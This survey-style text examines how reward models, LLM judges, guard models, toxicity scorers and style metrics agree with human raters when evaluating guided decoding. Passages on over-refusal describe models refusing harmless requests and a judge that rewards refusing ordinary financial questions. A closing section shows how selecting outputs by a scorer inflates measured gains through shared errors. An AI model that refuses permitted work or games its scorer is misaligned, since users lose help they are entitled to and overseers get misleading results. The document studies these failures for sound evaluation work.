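Researchers usually test reward models by measuring pairwise accuracy on benchmarks of paired responses. The results depend heavily on how difficult the pairs are. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) reports that a reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, but 75.0% on RM-Bench, which has subtler differences between the responses. The ranking of two smaller models also changed, with GRM scoring higher than FsfairX on RewardBench (89.0% to 86.7%) but lower on RM-Bench (68.0% to 71.3%).

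A high score may not predict good results when the reward model guides decoding, and the direct evidence that it does comes from best-of-N. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that, with one 13-billion-parameter language model on programming and mathematics problems, reward models with higher accuracy on the benchmark produced larger best-of-N gains over greedy decoding. This is good evidence because the answers can be marked right or wrong without a judge, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for helpfulness on open-ended requests. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which covers several domains, are also a strong signal of how useful a reward model is for best-of-N.

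The evidence is less favourable for training, which uses the rewards to update the language model's weights. *RewardBench 2* describes accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good results, because other features of the training set-up matter too. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after training.

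Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained language models on these pairs. The 70-billion-parameter reward model was the most accurate on both benchmarks but did not reliably produce the best language models. For example, Llama-3-8B reached a length-adjusted win rate of 40.6% when trained with it, and 44.0% when trained with the much smaller FsfairX and a simple length penalty. GPT-4 Turbo judged these comparisons, so they show that two automatic measures disagree, but not which one people would agree with.

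Best-of-N resembles the benchmarks more than training does, because best-of-N and the benchmarks both use the reward model to rank finished responses. Token-level guidance resembles them less, because it depends on scores for unfinished text. A high benchmark score is therefore a reason to try a reward model for best-of-N, but a much weaker reason to use it in a token-level method like ARGS.

### Testing whether a judge can replace raters

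Deciding whether a judge is good enough requires a rule as well as a score, such as a kappa of 0.5 or an accuracy of 79%. Calderon and colleagues propose one, the alternative annotator test, which compares the judge with each rater in turn. It needs at least three raters and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
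2. Calculate J, the share of items on which the judge matches the remaining raters at least as well as the omitted rater does, and H, the share on which the omitted rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Choose an allowance ε for the fact that the judge is cheaper. Use a paired t-test to check whether J > H − ε.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

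Suppose that, over 100 items, the judge matches the other raters better on 15, the omitted rater matches them better on 25, and they tie on the other 60. Then J = 0.75 and H = 0.85. With ε = 0.2, the test statistic is (0.10 − 0.20) / 0.063 = −1.6, just short of the −1.66 required. With 200 items and the same proportions, it would be −2.3, so the judge would beat this rater before the correction despite doing worse.

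Calderon and colleagues suggest setting the allowance, ε, at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. In their experiments, nearly every judge failed when ε was below 0.05 and passed when it was above 0.3. A large allowance is hard to justify when comparing two decoding methods, because the judge's errors can outweigh a small difference between them, however much money the judge saves.

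On MT-Bench, none of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tested passed, even with ε = 0.2. GPT-4o, the best of them, matched the majority label on 68% of items. Its average J of 0.77 is less impressive than it looks, because J counts ties as successes, as the win-tie rate does. This result isn't strong evidence against LLM judges, because each item had only about two raters on average and the models date from 2024.

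The test also requires each rater to label a reasonable number of the same items as the others, at least 30 for the t-test. Crowd workers often label only a few. Omar and colleagues, who include all three creators of the earlier test, designed a version without this requirement, using the panels described above. Write A for alpha with three people and B for alpha after the judge replaces one of them. The judge passes if

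B − A + 0.1 × (1 − A) > 0

in at least 95% of resamples of the data. The last term lets disagreement rise by up to a tenth. In simulations with known correct answers and 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were better than the human raters, and fewer than 5% of those that were worse.

On MultiPref, where A is 0.28, the allowance is 0.07, so B has to be reliably above 0.21. Only two of the three pairs of ratings in the mixed panel involve the judge, so the judge's agreement with people can be further below A than B is. If the judge uses each label about as often as people do, a B of 0.21 means that agreement between the judge and a person is about 0.17, compared with 0.28 between two people. The lower figure applies to a study that uses the judge for every rating.

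The allowance also grows as human agreement falls. In the simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass when alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

Both tests use the raters' shared opinion as the target, so neither can detect errors that the judge and raters share. Each result is also for one task and one set of raters. Skewed labels can make the results misleading too. In SummEval, human raters gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency with the source. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the earlier test on this quality, even though its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.12 across the whole dataset.

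For guided decoding, the most important omission is that neither test checks which method the judge's errors favour. A judge could pass even if most of its errors favoured the guided response, like the second judge in the earlier example. Researchers can check this with the same ratings by counting how often the judge prefers each method's response when human raters preferred the other.

### Ordinary and selected responses

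The studies above measured agreement on ordinary responses or on pairs that researchers had designed to be difficult. Agreement may be lower on responses from guided decoding.

Suppose a scorer gives its highest scores to a type of response that people dislike, and that 2% of a model's ordinary responses are of this type. An agreement study with 200 responses would include about four of them, too few to change the measured agreement much. But best-of-16 guided by this scorer will choose such a response whenever the 16 samples include at least one, which happens on 1 − 0.98¹⁶ = 28% of prompts. An evaluation scorer with the same weakness would count these responses as improvements, even if it had agreed closely with people on ordinary text.

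The raters in a replacement test should therefore compare guided and greedy responses from the study itself, generated at the guidance strength the researchers plan to report.

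## Agreement with human raters on safety

Safety scorers usually classify one response at a time instead of comparing two, and researchers report the share of responses that the scorer labels toxic or harmful. Two error rates show how well a scorer matches human labels. The false negative rate is the share of harmful responses that it labels safe, and the false positive rate is the share of safe responses that it labels harmful. Raw agreement combines both kinds of error, so when harmful responses are rare, a scorer that labels everything safe can still have high agreement with human raters.

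### Toxicity scores

Toxic text is rude or unpleasant enough to make people leave a conversation. The standard tool for scoring it has long been Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and its Counter Abuse Technology team. Perspective gives each text a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find it toxic. Researchers usually count text that scores above 0.5 as toxic.

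Many tests use RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The language model writes its own continuation of each prompt, and Perspective scores it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, describe three ways to summarise the scores:

- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that score above 0.5.
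- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.
- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

Only the toxic fraction is suitable for a comparison with greedy decoding. Suppose each continuation has a 4% chance of being toxic. With 25 different samples per prompt, the toxicity probability, which is the chance that at least one sample is toxic, is 1 − 0.96²⁵ = 64%. Greedy decoding writes the same continuation 25 times, so its toxicity probability is 4%. A guided method that uses sampling would therefore look much worse than greedy decoding on toxicity probability, even if its individual responses were no more toxic.

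The toxic fraction also depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, so a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 lowers it, but a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

Perspective scores the text without the user's request and relies heavily on offensive words. Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short texts to test it. Perspective gave a sexual remark phrased as a compliment a toxicity score of 0.23, while the researchers gave it 0.85. Perspective also labelled as toxic all 18 harmless sentences that contained swear words. The test exaggerates how often Perspective misses toxic text, because the researchers kept many of the examples only after checking that they scored below 0.5. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech dataset, Perspective did almost as well as GPT-3, which had done much better on the 250 texts.

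People disagree about toxicity too. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) asked 17,280 people to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When Perspective gave a 90% likelihood of toxicity, only half of the participants agreed. In a pilot study, the overall human rating was "not toxic" for comments that scored between 0.5 and 0.7, so the usual threshold was too low for these raters. Other things being equal, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times the odds of rating a comment as toxic.

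### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw retrained the Perspective model while researchers were relying on it and did not announce every update, so two papers could report scores from different versions without anyone knowing.

Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 in the published scores, which dated from 2020 or earlier, to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way.

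They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

This is a particular problem for steering methods, because papers often copy their baselines' scores from earlier papers. UDDIA, a method for reducing toxicity, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, but Pozzobon and colleagues got 23.6% when they rescored the same text a few months later. A new method that produced equally toxic text would have appeared almost ten percentage points better than UDDIA's published result. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring the baselines' text every time and publishing all generated text with its scores and the scoring date.

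Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. After that, researchers can still consult stored scores, but they won't be able to rescore old outputs or score a new method's outputs on the same scale.

Researchers often used Perspective both to build datasets and methods and to evaluate the results, a problem that better version control would not have fixed. Its scores determined which sentences went into RealToxicityPrompts and which prompts counted as toxic, and it then scored the models' continuations. Researchers also used its scores to choose or label training data for methods that they later tested with Perspective. If a method learned to avoid harmless swearing, its score would improve because Perspective mistakenly rates such swearing as toxic.

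A replacement should therefore be independent of the methods it tests. A classifier with downloadable weights would let researchers keep the exact version and reuse it years later, provided they also recorded the threshold and any prompt. Its developers should document who labelled the training data and what instructions the labellers followed, so others can trace its biases. Even then, a fixed classifier can make the same mistake every time, so new studies still need human labels for some of their own outputs.

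### Harmful answers

A chat model can give dangerous help in polite language, which a toxicity score is likely to miss. Researchers therefore send the model harmful requests and measure the share that it answers. The scorer needs both the request and the response, because a response like "Yes, that will work" can be harmless or dangerous depending on the request.

A scorer that classified only the request would be useless for comparing guided with greedy decoding, since both get the same requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the safety of the response from that of the request in a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 question-response pairs. A refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe, while a vague or educational question can still lead to an unsafe answer. The benchmark also includes a "disputed" label for cases where the correct label is unclear.

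The scorer can be an LLM judge or a guard model, which is a classifier trained to detect unsafe content. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) uses three guard models and labels a response unsafe if at least two of them flag it. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels a response as safe or unsafe according to a list of hazards. Google's ShieldGemma gives separate probabilities for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content, and the benchmark counts the response as flagged if any of them exceeds 0.5. Allen AI's WildGuard labels harm and refusal separately.

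Raising a guard model's threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No threshold is standard for responses. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses, while *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports performance at 0.5 and an average over all thresholds. The average measures how well a guard model ranks responses by risk, not whether a particular study chose a good threshold.

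### False alarms and missed harm

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four guard models on 100 responses, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human raters. A language model then rewrote the responses in the style of a story. New human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels, so any change in the guard models' error rates came from the change in style.

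| Guard model | False negatives, original | False positives, original | False negatives, story | False positives, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

One response is worth two percentage points here, so the small differences mean little. The larger ones could easily distort a comparison between decoding methods. If h is the true share of harmful responses, the share that a guard model reports is

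reported share = h × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − h) × false positive rate

Suppose 5% of the greedy responses are harmful. With WildGuard's original error rates, the reported share is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.12 = 16.3%. If a guided method writes in the style of a story but is just as harmful, the reported share is 0.05 × 0.88 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 10.1%. The reported share falls by more than a third, although the actual share is still 5%.

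The same example shows why accuracy on a balanced test set can mislead. When half the responses are harmful, 89% of WildGuard's harmful labels are correct, but that share falls to 30% when only 5% of responses are harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the share of a judge's verdicts that are correct changes with the mix of responses, even if its error rates stay the same.

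False positives can also hide a real improvement. *SARSteer* (2025) steers models that take audio input by changing their internal activity to encourage refusals. Human raters checked an LLM judge's labels for 500 responses. The judge missed 3 of the 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave harmless context, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. The paper argues that if steering produces more of these responses, the judge will underestimate the gain in safety.

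Other studies report similarly high agreement between LLM judges and people. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five judges matched the majority of three human raters on 89.6% of 500 responses, with a kappa of 0.78 for harm. The human raters' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.84.

Agreement figures depend on how many borderline cases the sample includes. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed. After two raters settled their differences, only 132 of the 240 responses were clearly safe or clearly harmful. Even on these, GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%). The sample for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) was harder still, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful in adversarial tests. Other judges did little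 better than chance on this sample.

Guided decoding may produce more borderline responses than greedy decoding, such as answers that include warnings but still give some dangerous help. Automated judges may therefore agree with human raters less often on guided text.

### Sensitivity to the judge's instructions

An LLM judge's safety labels also depend on its prompt. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 12 prompts that shared the same definition of harm. The judge used them to label six models' responses to 400 requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and most of this range came from rewording prompts with the same structure. For GPT-4.1, the share varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Labels for copyright responses varied most across prompts, while the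 judge labeled none of the harassment responses harmful under any prompt.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which judge prompt was best. It does show that harm rates from papers with different judge prompts aren't comparable. Using one prompt for both decoding methods helps, but may not settle which is safer. The safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks under every prompt, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had similar harm rates, sometimes swapped ranks. Guided and greedy outputs from one model may have similarly close harm rates, so their order could also depend on the prompt.

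Writing a more precise definition of safety into the prompt may not help much either. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) finds that safety judges mostly apply their built-in definition even when the prompt gives a different one. A researcher who wants to apply a particular policy needs to check that the judge follows it.

Judges also disagree about what a safe response is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges on requests about violence and other overt harms, and on requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas such as finance. The judges generally agreed more on the overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges did not. If Haiku scored the evaluation, a guided method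 could improve its safety score by refusing ordinary questions about money.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated the responses into five languages. On the advice requests, Command-A's safety labels agreed across languages 98.7% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.09. Almost all of its labels were the same, so the high agreement is weak evidence that it could distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice.

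### Over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers send harmless requests and count how many the model refuses. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench include harmless requests that look sensitive, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They also include unsafe requests, which researchers leave out when calculating the over-refusal rate. Because every remaining request is harmless, the scorer only has to decide whether the model refused.

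Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" is an unreliable way to classify responses. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a detector based on fixed phrases missed most unsafe answers and most soft refusals, which avoid the request without openly declining it. The paper's LLM judge did much better, with a kappa of 0.86 for unsafe answers, though it was compared with only one human annotator.

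*Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) compared an LLM judge with human labels on 200 responses, 100 to harmful requests and 100 to harmless ones. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93.5% of the responses. Of the 13 disagreements, 8 were about whether a short, evasive answer was a refusal, and only 3 confused a refusal with a harmful answer. This judge's harm rates are probably more reliable than its refusal rates, because the refusal rate depends on whether evasive answers count as refusals.

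Scores for harm, over-refusal and helpfulness have to appear together, because a useless decoder can get a perfect score on one or two of them. The figures in this table are invented.

| Decoder | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 12% | 4% | 7.1 |
| Guided | 5% | 6% | 7.2 |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
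| Writes nonsense | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |

The decoder that refuses everything has a perfect harm score but scores poorly on over-refusal and helpfulness. The decoder that writes nonsense has perfect scores for both harm and over-refusal, and only its helpfulness rating is low.

The last row is a realistic concern for guided decoding, since too much guidance can make text incoherent. The judge prompt in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) defines refusals and incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. This is reasonable for measuring harm, and the judges' labels agreed with people's about 94% of the time. But under this rule, guidance strong enough to make text incoherent would improve the safety score.

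A less extreme method can exchange one kind of error for another. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) compared guard models in a system that researches questions and writes reports. With GPT-5 as the guard, the system stopped 62.53% of harmful cases and refused 5.90% of harmless requests, compared with 53.61% and 3.73% with GPT-4o. Neither guard is better on both measures, and the same may be true of guided and greedy decoding. Researchers can test this by adjusting the guidance strength until the guided method refuses as many harmless requests as greedy decoding does, then comparing harm and helpfulness.

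## Agreement with human raters on style and fluency

Most of the evidence on style scorers comes from style transfer, in which a model changes a text's style, such as by making it more formal or more positive, while keeping its meaning. In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) separately measure how much the style changed, how much of the content was preserved, and whether the result reads as if a person wrote it. When they varied the settings of three style transfer models, content preservation and naturalness tended to fall as the change in style grew. Raising the guidance weight could have the same effect in guided decoding, and a style score alone would not show it.

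These studies mostly report correlations with human ratings. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship.

### Three rewrites of one sentence

Suppose a user asks for a formal version of "hey, can you send me the report by friday? i need it for the meeting", and three decoders respond as follows:

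- A: "Could you please send me the report by Monday? I need it for the meeting."
- B: "hi, can you send me the report by friday? i need it for the meeting"
- C: "I would be grateful to receive the report by Friday, as it is required for the meeting."

A is formal but has the wrong day, B has the right day but is still informal, and C is correct. In the table below, word overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. The other rows show what accurate scorers would report.

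| | A (wrong day) | B (still informal) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality classifier | Formal | Informal | Formal |
| Word overlap with the original | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| LLM judge asked whether the meaning changed | Yes | No | No |
| Fluency scorer | Fluent | Fluent | Fluent |

The classifier flags B, and the judge flags A. Word overlap scores C lowest because C has the most new wording, which the user asked for.

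Combining the measurements can make this worse. If formal counts as 1 and informal as 0, multiplying the classifier's result by the word overlap gives 0.80 for A, 0 for B and 0.56 for C, so A scores highest despite having the wrong day. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) tested a real score of this kind for detoxification (rewriting offensive text politely). The score multiplies the probability that the text is non-toxic, its similarity to the original and its character overlap with a human-written answer. In all nine languages they studied, it matched human ratings less well than two combinations with better components.

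*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared many scorers with human ratings of sentiment changes and detoxification. These are some of its Pearson correlations for English.

| Measurement | Scorer | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Attribute | GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attribute | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | 0.20 |
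| Content | BLEU | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Content | Embedding similarity | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Content | GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Fluency | GPT-2 perplexity | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Fluency | GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Overall | Best older metrics combined | 0.32 | −0.04 |
| Overall | GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

GPT-4's overall score matches people's overall ratings fairly well, but it can't show whether a guided method improved the tone while making the content worse.

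### Whether the text has the requested attribute

The usual metric is a classifier trained on examples of two styles, such as formal and informal sentences. A method's score is the share of its outputs that the classifier assigns to the requested style. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reviewed earlier papers on formality and reported that 59% of the time this approach failed to pick the system that people rated best, though only about ten papers allowed the comparison.

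The classifiers do well on text like their training data. Briakou and colleagues tested a formality classifier on human-written sentences in four languages, and its F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 86 to 90 out of 100. But it made more mistakes on text of intermediate formality, which included most system outputs. Scores from a model trained to rate formality on a seven-point scale had Spearman correlations of 0.59 to 0.72 with human ratings of the outputs.

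A yes-or-no classifier can also miss a partial improvement. If it gives the greedy response a 20% probability of being formal and the guided response 45%, it labels both informal. Mir and colleagues therefore measured the change in the classifier's probabilities, counting a change in the wrong direction as negative. This raised the average correlation with human ratings only from 0.54 to 0.56, which is within the margin of error.

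Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much better than the classifier at judging sentiment, but Llama-3.1-8B was much worse. Llama's poor result was partly due to the answer format. When it gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a rating, its correlation for English sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.49.

An individual's writing style is much harder to score than sentiment, which is often clear from a few words. In *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) had language models rewrite texts in ten languages to match the style of a writing sample. Three people rated each result and agreed well on style (average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), but the best of 32 metrics had a Spearman correlation of only about 0.40 with their ratings. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, reached 0.38, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.8.

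All three judges did well at rating leakage, which is unwanted content from the writing sample, with correlations of at least 0.73. The style differences were also large enough to see. On pairs where the human ratings clearly favoured one rewrite, Gemma's kappa for style was 0.52 and GPT-5.5's was 0.01.

Jangra and de Wynter also tested how useful each metric becomes after calibration. They used some of the human ratings to train a model that converts a metric's output into a predicted rating, then measured its errors on other items:

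quality = (error from always guessing the average − metric's error) / (error from always guessing the average − one rater's error)

A metric scores 0 if it is no better than guessing the average, and 1 if it predicts the raters' consensus as well as a single rater does. On style, the two best single metrics were a general-purpose embedding and a count of text copied word for word. Both scored 0.43, ahead of every LLM judge. A combination of all the metrics scored 0.78.

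This is a large gain, but it depends on having human ratings for the same task and language. Embedding similarity to the writing sample, for example, was associated with better style ratings in most languages but worse ones in Frisian and Japanese. The researchers also split the data by item rather than by the model that generated the text, so the calibration may not carry over to a new decoding method.

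Style embeddings turn texts into vectors that are meant to be close together when the writing style is similar, whatever the subject. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics on picking which of two texts was closer in style to a writing sample. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Metric | Same author or a different kind of writing | Same author or another author of the same kind of writing | LLM text written with or without a writing sample |
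|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance (style embedding) | 93% | 67% | 58% |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 87% | 70% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 81% | 68% |

The last column is closest to guided decoding, and the style embedding did not do much better than guessing there. However, the correct answers in this experiment came from how the texts were produced, not from human raters. A language model's output may not reflect the writing sample, in which case a metric that shows no difference is right.

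### Whether the content survived

The older content metrics compare a rewrite with the original by counting shared words or characters, or by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings, as ARGS does for coherence. Some appear to agree well with human raters. An early metric in *Style Transfer in Text* (2017) had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with human similarity ratings on 200 pairs. In tests by Briakou and colleagues, chrF, which counts shared character sequences, reached 0.59 to 0.75 across four languages. BLEU against a human-written reference, the most common choice in formality papers, reached only 0.00 to 0.31, since a good rewrite can use quite different words from the reference.

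Comparing a rewrite with the original has a different problem, because any change of style lowers the similarity. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, suspected that ordinary test data hid this problem because the successful rewrites in it happened to stay close to the original. To test this, they built a set of 500 rewrites. Each original sentence had two, one that changed the style a lot but kept the meaning and one that changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. In one headline, for example, the error turned a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil into a lunch with Brazil's first lady.

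| Content metric | Average correlation on ordinary system outputs | Correlation on the new test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B as a judge | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The judge's prompt specified the intended style change, so the judge could allow for it, but the similarity metrics had no such information. The test set exaggerates the metrics' weakness because the researchers made the rewrites with errors closer to the original than those without errors. However, rewrites A and C above also differ in this way, and guided decoding can produce both kinds.

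On ordinary outputs, LLM judges have no consistent advantage over similarity scores. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, in English, embedding similarity did better than GPT-4 on sentiment and worse on detoxification. In most of the nine languages Protasov and colleagues tested, a similarity score using both the original and a human-written answer beat every general-purpose LLM judge they tried. Similarity scores may be enough when a rewrite needs only a few new words.

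Another option is to hide the style words before comparing the texts. Mir and colleagues trained a simple sentiment classifier and replaced the words that most influenced its decisions with a placeholder. This also raised human raters' agreement on content preservation from a kappa of 0.17 to 0.30, probably because they no longer had to decide which words to ignore. Masking is less suitable for formality, which often depends on how the whole sentence is constructed.

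Many prompts for guided decoding are ordinary questions, so there is no original text to preserve. Scoring the guided response by its similarity to the greedy one would penalise the change of style and reward repeating any mistakes in the greedy response. It makes more sense to have a judge list the facts and advice that differ between the two responses, then check which version is right.

### Whether the text reads well

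Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_n,

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_n) / n )

If every token has a probability of 0.2, the perplexity is 5. Researchers treat text with lower perplexity as more fluent, because ungrammatical text is usually hard to predict.

However, bland and repetitive text can score as more fluent when fluency is measured by perplexity, because it is easy to predict. Suppose a decoder writes a 20-token sentence in which each token has a probability of 0.2, then repeats it four times. If each repeated token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the text falls from 5 to about 1.5.

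Perplexity also favours greedy decoding. Guided decoding selects some less probable tokens, so perplexity under the same language model will usually rise even if the text reads just as well. Scoring with a different language model reduces this bias but may not remove it, since language models tend to assign high probability to the same phrases.

Perplexity agrees poorly with human ratings. Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation between perplexity and human ratings of naturalness. In the five combinations of task and language that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the Pearson correlation for GPT-2 perplexity ranged from −0.11 to 0.17. Briakou and colleagues found higher Spearman correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 for a simple language model. They found correlations of 0.46 to 0.61 for pseudo-likelihood, which hides one token at a time and measures how well a model predicts it from the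 words on both sides.

Even GPT-4's fluency ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with human ratings in English detoxification. This may be because most text from current language models is fluent, which leaves little variation to measure. If so, a fluency scorer is more useful for detecting text that breaks down at high guidance weights than for ranking two good responses.

People agree more about fluency when they compare two texts than when they rate each one alone. In Mir and colleagues' study, agreement between raters had a kappa of 0.53 when they chose the more natural of two texts. When they rated each text separately, kappa was 0.17 or 0.31, depending on which ratings counted as natural.

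MAUVE measures how closely a set of outputs resembles a set of human-written texts. It turns every text into an embedding, groups the embeddings into clusters, and compares how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. A score close to 1 means the distributions are similar. A decoder that gives every user nearly the same answer will score low even if each answer reads well, a problem that perplexity would not detect.

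MAUVE gives one score to a whole set of responses, so it can't show which ones are bad, and testing it against people requires human rankings of whole systems. It is also a poor check on content, because a decoder could write the wrong day in every message and the set could still look like ordinary formal messages. The human texts used for comparison need to be in the requested style, or a successful change of style will lower the score.

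### When a rule is better

When a style request itself defines success, a rule is a better measure than a learned scorer. If the user asks for fewer than 100 words, three bullet points or valid JSON, a short program can check the response exactly and will give the same result years later. An LLM judge can miscount, and it may give an overlong response a passing score because the content is good.

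Reading level is a less clear case. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Rewrite C has 17 words and 23 syllables in one sentence, so its grade is 7.0. Changing it to "I would be grateful to receive the report by Friday. It is required for the meeting." lowers the grade to 3.8, although the text is hardly any easier to understand. The formula is a good way to check whether a decoder writes shorter sentences and words, but a guided method that uses it as its scorer could lower the grade just by adding full stops.

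Rules are usually too crude to measure qualities such as warmth or politeness. Counting the word "please", for example, would raise the score of a rude message that contained it. Length is still worth reporting beside any learned style score, because it is easy to measure and can show that a gain in "detail" or "warmth" came with responses twice as long.

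## What selecting by a score does to that score

A response can get a high guidance score because it is good or because the scorer made a mistake in its favour. If the evaluation scorer makes some of the same mistakes, it will overrate the guided text by an amount we can estimate with a simple model.

### Shared errors

Write q for a response's true quality, P for its guidance score and E for its evaluation score:

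P = q + e₁

E = q + e₂

Suppose that quality q and the scorers' errors e₁ and e₂ vary between sampled responses, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Quality is independent of both errors, but the errors have a correlation of c, which is 0 if the scorers make unrelated mistakes and 1 if one scorer does both jobs.

Best-of-N keeps the response with the highest P, which has these effects:

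1. P has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is √2. If m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, the chosen response has an average P of m√2.
2. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of P, so on average each makes up half of a high score. True quality therefore rises by m/√2, and so does e₁.
3. On average, e₂ rises by c times as much as e₁. The evaluation score therefore rises by m/√2 + c × m/√2 = (1 + c)m/√2.

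| N | m | True gain | Measured gain, c = 0.5 | Measured gain, same scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.50 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.66 | 2.49 | 3.31 |

Suppose one scorer selects the outputs and another measures the gain. Each score is true quality plus an error that is independent of quality and has the same variance, and the two scorers' errors have correlation c. If c = 0.5, a third of the measured gain comes from error rather than quality. Using the same scorer for both roles raises that share to half. A held-out scorer removes the inflation only if c = 0.

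When the scorers are less accurate, the measured gain overstates the true gain by more. If both errors have variance s² instead of 1, the measured gain is 1 + cs² times the true gain. With s = 2 and c = 0.5, best-of-16 has a true gain of 0.79 and a measured gain of 2.37.

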